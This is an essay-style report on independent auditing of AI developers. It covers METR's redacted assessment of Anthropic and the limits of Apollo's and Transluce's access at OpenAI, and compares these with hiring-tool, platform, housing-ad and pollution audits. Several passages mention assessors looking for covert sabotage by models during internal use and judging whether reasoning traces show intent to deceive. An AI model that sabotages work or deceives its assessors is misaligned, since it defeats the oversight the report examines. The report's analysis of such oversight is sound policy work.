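METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much a right to redact can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI.

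METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially in a report about how AI speeds up AI research, because if Anthropic has found an effective way to use AI in its research, publishing the details could help its competitors go faster.

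The redactions still make the estimate hard for readers to judge. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The redacted evidence might help readers choose between these figures. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts can't propose a different interpretation without seeing the evidence.

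METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It put a statement about the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The arrangement did give the public a second assessment that it would not otherwise have had. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

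According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The two descriptions could both be true, but they would give readers quite different impressions. METR could not have pointed this out without access to the private version.

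### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo considers the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI, and calls it "meta-transparency". A report that assessors found no covert sabotage means very little if OpenAI showed them only a small part of one model's training instead of letting them search everything. If Apollo couldn't disclose such limits, OpenAI could restrict the search and still benefit from the reassuring result.

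Apollo used the right less than three weeks after the pilot was announced. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

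Transluce's version of the right is more systematic. It will publish a record of the access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is better than a general statement that access was limited, because readers can judge each refusal separately. The record also gives OpenAI a reason to avoid refusals it would struggle to defend.

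Under the right, readers learn that evidence is missing but still can't see it. A company that cares more about secrecy than criticism can accept a paragraph saying that it withheld the evidence. The company also decides what is confidential, whereas in the Austrian credit case that decision belonged to an authority or a court. A neutral reviewer could do the same for embedded assessments by checking whether each redaction protects a secret. OpenAI's committee could perhaps do some of this work, but an outside body would be more convincing.

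Apollo's rules on conversations with staff are stricter than its rules on documents. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a loan officer tells an assessor working at the lender that nobody on the team opens the bank statements on Fridays. Under the same rule, the assessor could publish this only after finding it in the logs or getting the lender to confirm it formally. If the lender declined, the assessor could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the officer had said.

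Verifying such remarks makes sense, since one employee may be mistaken or bear a grudge. But the rule also prevents Apollo from publishing what several employees said independently unless OpenAI agrees, even if the employees are right and Apollo tells readers that the remarks are unconfirmed. An ordinary auditor could publish them with that caveat.

### How close to an employee?

Many researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the pilots' narrow scopes and said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone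 else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI first.

Von Arx mainly argues that employees help assessors find what they have overlooked. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, since OpenAI's researchers explained how they had built the datasets. An assessor who can only request records has to know they exist. If an employee mentions a second message board over lunch, the assessor can ask for it the same afternoon.

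OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on such assurances, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

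Companies also have reasons to treat assessors differently from staff. An assessor may soon work for a competitor, and someone who reads a company's Slack will see customers' problems and employees' medical appointments as well as safety discussions. These are good reasons not to let assessors read everything, but weaker reasons to stop them from searching the channels where engineers discuss the model under assessment.

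Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a more useful standard than how closely an assessor resembles an employee. It proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a specific safety claim by the developer. The access they need then depends on the claim. To test "our models have not attempted sabotage during internal use", for example, assessors would need records of internal use but not the payroll system, which some employees can see. Apollo adds that assessors need enough resources and that companies must consider their findings when making decisions.

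By this standard, the narrow scopes are acceptable only if OpenAI makes equally narrow claims. OpenAI can cite an assessment of one training run to support a claim about that run, but should not cite it as proof that its models are safe in general.

### Three dismissals

Assessors also need employees to feel safe talking to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Another, Mikita Balesni, had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

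OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken its trust. The company told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

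Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify giving outside assessors less access.

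Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons not to, since details about former employees are private and the information in question may still be sensitive. Companies also have to be able to discipline someone who leaks secrets, even to an assessor.

But the dismissals could discourage employees from speaking to assessors even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who notices a gap in the records OpenAI gave Apollo now knows that the company dismissed METR's main contact, and that the contact blames his conversations with METR for his dismissal. The safest choice for that engineer is to say nothing. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what employees may tell assessors, promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules, and letting the Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal of someone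 who has worked with an assessor. Assessors could then report how many employees had approached them and how many conversations OpenAI had refused to allow.

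## Results of mandatory algorithm audits and researcher access

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their assessors access voluntarily. Employers, social media platforms and one large advertising company have had less choice, and their experience shows what companies hand over when a law or a court requires it.

| Rule | Who must open up | What they open, and to whom | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
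| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Employers that rely on certain hiring software | Selection rates by sex and race, to an independent auditor | A summary on the employer's website |
| Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), first reports in late 2024 | Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU | Evidence that they comply with the Act, to an auditing firm | A yearly audit report, minus confidential parts |
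| Article 40 of the same Act, in full operation since October 2025 | The same companies | Internal data, to approved researchers | The researchers' findings |
| Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department | Meta | Figures on who saw housing advertisements, to an outside reviewer | Regular compliance reports |

### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group:

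$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most selected group that the tool selects}}$$

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under another law.

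Now suppose that another 40 candidates didn't state their sex. The auditor leaves them out of the ratio and reports only how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much such gaps could matter. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140 and their ratio would be 0.64 instead of the published 0.9. If the tool advanced all 40 women, the ratio would be 1.21.

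The law also lets auditors pool data from different jobs, and even from different employers that use the same tool. Pooling can hide a disadvantage completely:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 45 of 150 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 85 of 200 (42.5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.18 |

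In this invented example, women do worse in both jobs but better in the pooled figures, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of ratio, and that its worked example seems to merge all the data.

### What New York's employers posted

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about the tool. The 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

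Those numbers don't prove that anyone broke the law, even though they look bad. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the tool's output.

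*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have sent its notice by email. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have posted the documents somewhere obscure, or be hiding an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

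Some employers probably hid audits. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. The maximum fine is about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so a lawyer might well advise a client with bad results to risk the fine. In the audits the Cornell study found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8.

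Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because one audit contains many ratios and a few low ones can affect a large share of audits. The low ratios also show that some employers published unflattering figures.

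The audits were often poor evidence. In 83% of them, some candidates' race or sex was missing, and in several, the candidates with missing data outnumbered the rest. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios the researchers could do the calculation for might really have been below 0.8. Even if the candidates with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, 28% might have been. Auditors also disagreed about which group to use for comparison, so more than half of the audits contained a ratio above one, which is impossible under the law's definition.

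If an employer has too few past cases, the auditor may use test data. Some auditors generated candidates' scores at random. Random scores treat every group alike on average, so the results don't show whether the tool does. The reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted on tools from one vendor, HireVue, seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

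Auditors' limited access to the tools is part of the problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. But most employers lease their tools, and the vendor holds the training data and the software. The law puts duties only on the employer, so an auditor can look inside the tool only if the vendor agrees.

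### Enforcement in New York

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the city agency that enforces the law was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. The agency had chosen to educate employers first and had received few complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that helps explain why complaints were rare. When the Comptroller's auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

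The agency had also checked 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency's check did not cover companies that had posted no audit.

The agency agreed to carry out ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will send complaints to the right place, consult the city's technology office and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. Timko and Schmidt still expect firmer enforcement, but their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit.

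The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) counts algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The agency now has the means to look for violations, but employers will still decide for themselves whether the law covers them unless the council changes the law's scope. For now, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

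Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues. The law avoids meaningless audits, but candidates will learn only that a tool assessed them and what data it used.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

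The Digital Services Act makes clear who is covered, because the European Commission publishes a list of designated platforms and search engines. Each must hire an auditing firm every year. For every duty, the firm gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and adds recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The company must then explain what it will do about the recommendations, as Google did in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

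Large accounting firms do many of the audits. EY audited at least nine services in the first round, including YouTube, Facebook and Apple's App Store, judging by the reports listed in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). KPMG audited TikTok, and BDO audited X in 2025.

| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services due for an audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 18 | 19 |
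| Positive with comments | 0 | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Positive | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Stripchat) |
| Not published with the rest | 0 | 2 (Temu, XNXX) |

The counts come from Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* and *From regulation to reality*. A single failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, which makes the auditors look severe. Compact also counts as negative both adverse opinions, where the failure is general, and qualified opinions, where the company complies except in specified respects. The overall opinions are therefore uninformative without the results for individual duties.

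The auditors found the most fault with duties that are easy to check. For instance, when someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of the audit reports for 2024 and 2025 gave a negative opinion on this duty. An auditor can test it by drawing a sample of these messages and checking whether each one went out on time and mentioned the right to appeal.

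The Act's most ambitious duties are much harder to audit. Platforms must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as threats to elections or children's health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In the first round of audits, most opinions on these duties were positive, sometimes with comments, and only X received negative ones, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors largely checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the Act's requirements, so a platform could pass even if it had thoroughly documented the wrong risks.

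Auditors also issued four disclaimers, in which they declined to give an opinion, for companies that the Commission was already investigating over these duties. This left the public without an opinion in the cases where there was most reason to want one. The caution is understandable, since an auditor doesn't want to give an opinion that the regulator contradicts a few months later.

The same audit verdict can mean different things, even for a duty as narrow as the requirement that platforms let people who post advertising label it as such. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms that influencers use and found that all had passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 first-round audit reports and found that auditors had serious difficulty verifying the figures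 that platforms publish about themselves. This is worrying because checking those figures is one of the main reasons to have an auditor.

The DSA audit reports are better than New York's in some ways, since they are long and describe their methods. BDO's *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) on X includes an appendix on its tests and sampling. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also describes reports as useful when they reveal the benchmarks a platform set for itself, because critics can then dispute those benchmarks.

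Evidence that the platforms changed is harder to find. KPMG lists the same problem areas in the second year as in the first, including the rules on reporting illegal content. Liberties, a European civil rights organisation, compared two years of the platforms' own risk reports and found no meaningful progress in how the platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate. But these findings cover only two rounds, and a company that receives its first report in the autumn has little time to rebuild anything before the next audit period ends.

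### Researcher access under Article 40

Under Article 37, the platform picks the auditor, and the Act sets the questions. Under Article 40, outside researchers choose what to study, and a public authority decides whether the platform must give them the data. It is the most developed legal form of structured access now in use. A request for data that isn't public goes through these steps:

1. Researchers describe the project, the data they need and how they will protect it. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them.
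2. The national authority in the country where the platform is based checks the application. For many of the largest platforms this is Ireland's media regulator. It has 80 working days to decide.
3. If it approves, the authority sends the platform a reasoned request, which states the data, the deadline and the form of access. For sensitive data this may be a secure environment, where researchers can analyse records but can't take copies away.
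4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so on only two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request.
5. The authority decides whether to change the request, again within 15 days.

OpenAI can decline an assessor's request without offering an alternative, but under step 4, a platform that objects to an Article 40 request has to offer one, and someone else decides whether it is good enough. If lenders had a similar duty, a university team could ask for a year of decisions with coded surnames. A lender could object that the files would reveal its credit policy, but it would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the team run its analysis on the lender's own computers.

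The procedure is slow. It opened on 29 October 2025, and an application filed that day could have waited until about the end of February 2026 for the authority's decision. The platform could then have raised objections. This timetable suits a study of how a platform affects teenagers over several years, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is spreading in the week before an election.

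A separate part of Article 40 requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and how many people viewed them. No authority has to approve each project, so access depends on how the platform handles the request. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for breaking this rule. It found that X's terms forbade researchers from collecting public data themselves and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and blue checkmarks. X has challenged the decision in court. In October 2025 the Commission had reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were also making access to public data too difficult.

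The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so X's audits didn't start the case. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Digital Services Act, which led to 15 investigations and, so far, one fine.

### Meta's housing advertisements

The US Justice Department sued Meta in 2022, alleging that Meta's software discriminated by race and sex in choosing who saw housing ads. Meta settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available, and agreed to drop one of its targeting tools and build a system, called the Variance Reduction System, to reduce the disparities.

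The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement, given the audience the advertiser chose, with the people who did see it. If women make up 50% of the first group but receive 42% of the views, the variance is 8 percentage points. When the variance grows, the system changes how Meta bids for ad space so that more of the next views go to the underrepresented group. Meta doesn't ask users in the United States for their race, so it estimates race from surnames and where people live, and adds random noise to protect individuals. The invented lender could use this method to compare groups it has no labels for, although such estimates are often wrong about individuals.

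In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets. By the end of that year, the variance for sex had to be 10 points or less in 91.7% of housing advertisements, and the variance for estimated race and ethnicity had to be 10 points or less in 81%. The consulting firm Guidehouse would check the figures regularly. Meta had to give the firm any information it needed, and the court would settle disputes about what that included. Guidehouse reported that Meta was meeting the targets. The settlement was due to run until June 2026.

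Meta changed how its algorithm worked by a measured amount, and an outsider confirmed it. None of the other regimes has a comparable documented result. But Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by buying real advertisements and found weaknesses in the targets. The targets are based on views, so showing the same advertisement repeatedly to a few women can count as much as reaching many. Meta can also close a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group. In their tests, the system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person.

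Guidehouse correctly found that Meta had met the agreed numbers. The outside researchers asked whether those were the right numbers. They needed only an advertiser's account and some money, not special access.

### Where the findings were usable

Missing reports are much easier to identify when outsiders know who was required to report. Temu's and XNXX's audits were identifiable as missing in 2025 because both are on the Commission's list. But outsiders can't say that any particular employer whose website the Cornell students searched was missing a required audit. A law for AI systems could borrow the EU's approach by requiring operators to register each system they use for important decisions and to give a reason for any exemption they claim. An authority could then check a sample of the exemptions.

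The question must also be precise enough that two auditors would answer it the same way. Meta's targets were precise enough, and so is the rule on replying to people who report illegal content, but a requirement to take "reasonable" steps against risks to elections is not. New York's formula was also precise, yet auditors applied it to pooled, incomplete or invented data, so a rule should specify the data as well as the calculation. For the lender, the rule might require approval rates for each loan product, based only on the lender's own decisions. It might also limit how much group data can be missing before the auditor has to withhold a conclusion.

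Someone must also be able to act on a bad result. The court could have enforced Meta's targets. New York's law requires employers to publish their ratios but attaches no consequences to a low one. A low ratio may still cause trouble under other laws, a risk employers can avoid by not publishing. Setting a minimum ratio would help only if the authority also looked for employers that don't publish, since otherwise they would have another reason not to.

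Hiring tools closely resemble the lender's screener. Both sort people into those who advance and those who don't, so an auditor can count the outcomes, and both often run on another company's software. New York's experience with leased tools therefore applies almost directly. Just as an audit shared by HireVue's customers shows little about how one of them uses the tool, an audit of the developer's model would show little about the lender's refusals. Auditing research has the same gap. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a survey in which 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% examined the whole system.

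A general chatbot is harder to compare because it writes a different text for each of millions of tasks and so has no selection rate. Its developer is more like a social media platform, which also serves huge numbers of people, personalises what they see, changes its software constantly and holds nearly all the evidence. Article 40's procedure could probably work for chatbot logs, but the EU's AI Act gives researchers no similar right of access, so they have to negotiate with each developer.

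Chatbot data would need more protection, though. Much of what platforms hold began as posts that people chose to make public, but almost everything in a chatbot's logs is private, and people like Keller appear in them without knowing it. Researchers would normally have to study the logs in a secure environment, with no equivalent of the quick route for public data.

The comparison is weakest for dangerous abilities. A researcher can study how a platform affected an election from records of what it showed people, but records of past conversations may not show that a model can plan an intrusion, because nobody has yet asked it to. Detecting that ability requires tests on the model itself, and none of these four regimes gives an outsider the right to run them.

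## Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act both leave the audited company to hire its own auditor. An auditor who hopes to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, and better access to records doesn't remove that reason.

### What each party has at stake

Auditors aren't the only ones with a conflict of interest. Suppose someone has to check whether the invented lender's screener disadvantages applicants with Turkish surnames:

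| Party | What it wants | How that could distort the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | No evidence of a fault | It hires the firm with the gentlest reputation |
| Developer | To protect its secrets | It calls an embarrassing reasoning trace a trade secret |
| Supervisor | To have been right before | It cleared the last version of the screener, so it asks little about this one |
| Auditor | Next year's contract, or continued access | It softens a finding or doesn't press for missing files |
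| Applicant's lawyer | Evidence for a lawsuit | The lawyer looks only for refusals that seem discriminatory |

Nobody in the table has to lie. The auditor can simply write "some variation" where a stranger would have written "a large gap".

A lawyer's stake in the outcome is the easiest to manage, because everyone knows about it and the other side can dispute the lawyer's claims. In the ChatGPT copyright case, for instance, the publishers and OpenAI have the same 20 million conversations. An auditor's bias does more harm, because people rely on audits when they can't check the records themselves.

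### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much the auditor's incentives matter comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator.

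The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new arrangement with four parts:

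1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

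The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
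| Airborne dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading doesn't stand out. Auditors hired by the plants themselves reported 93% of dust readings as within the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The new arrangement removed most of the false reporting, though some seems to have continued (second row of the table).

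Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them. The difference therefore can't be due only to more honest firms joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group strongly affect that estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. It makes sense that the dirtiest plants improved most, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Its threats were credible because it had cut off water or electricity to about one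 plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own auditors.

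An audit of the lender's approval rates is fairly similar to a pollution audit, because a second team can measure the same thing. The second team should recheck the first auditor's files for errors and draw a fresh sample to see whether the first auditor chose files selectively. The fresh sample will give a slightly different answer even if everyone is honest. With 770 files per group, each estimate of the gap has a margin of error of 5 percentage points, so two independent estimates could easily differ by up to 7 points. A bonus for accuracy would have to allow for that difference.

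The method works much less well for other AI questions. Two honest assessors can read the same reasoning trace and disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone, and a bonus for agreement would discourage them from reporting an unusual reading, even when it is right. A second team also needs access to the same model, which METR didn't have in the Hugging Face investigation.

Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked at the plants in the first year, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it had room for. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of advanced AI, often in organisations with a single speciality. A regulator can't, for example, assign a group that specialises in biosecurity to look for deception.

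The repeat visits may be the most useful part to copy first. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of an advanced developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating one audit in five would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit. AI has no equivalent scheme yet, so people arguing about whether assessors are too lenient have no measurement comparable to Gujarat's 29%.

### The Meta election studies

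Auditors who take no money from the company they audit can still depend on it. Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers at Meta approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, about studying how Facebook and Instagram affected the election. The professors recruited 15 other academics. Meta paid for the research, but none of the academics took money from the company.

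According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academic researchers chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say on the text. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes this as full operational and intellectual independence.

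The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat through more than 500 hours of meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for future collaborations. His interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, explains why:

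- **Data.** Meta's researchers handled the raw data. The academics could check the code and watch analyses on a shared screen, but couldn't explore the data on their own computers.
- **Knowledge.** Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Meta refused one team data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.
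- **Timing.** Meta recommended finishing the experiments first, which its researchers expected to show the smallest effects. They were also the quickest to analyse, so the academics had a good reason to agree.
- **Scope.** Meta didn't let the academics invent new features to test.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Meta's Nick Clegg presented them as further evidence that the company's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* thought this claim went beyond the findings. The project's results on political advertising came out more than five years after the election, in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026).

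### Sixty-three changes to the feed

The academics' control over the text couldn't prevent the problem behind a later dispute. One of the four papers compared Facebook's normal feed from late September to late December 2020 with one that showed the newest posts first. It found that the normal feed contained about 41% less content from untrustworthy sources.

During those three months, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the normal feed to limit election misinformation, but the paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another Meta dataset and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. A considerable part of the normal feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later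 withdrew.

The 24% and the 41% aren't directly comparable, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't quite match. There is also no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election gave it an obvious reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues point out that a platform could change its algorithm to influence a study if it knew researchers were watching. Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm, although the academics had registered their plan in advance. An auditor of the lender's screener should insist on a dated list of changes to the model.

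### AI assessors who depend on goodwill

METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, but it has admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected judgement calls in drafting. It stands by its conclusions, though readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. An assessor with other work depends less on such invitations. A contributor from Redwood Research wrote in a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

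Assessors and developers also know each other socially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

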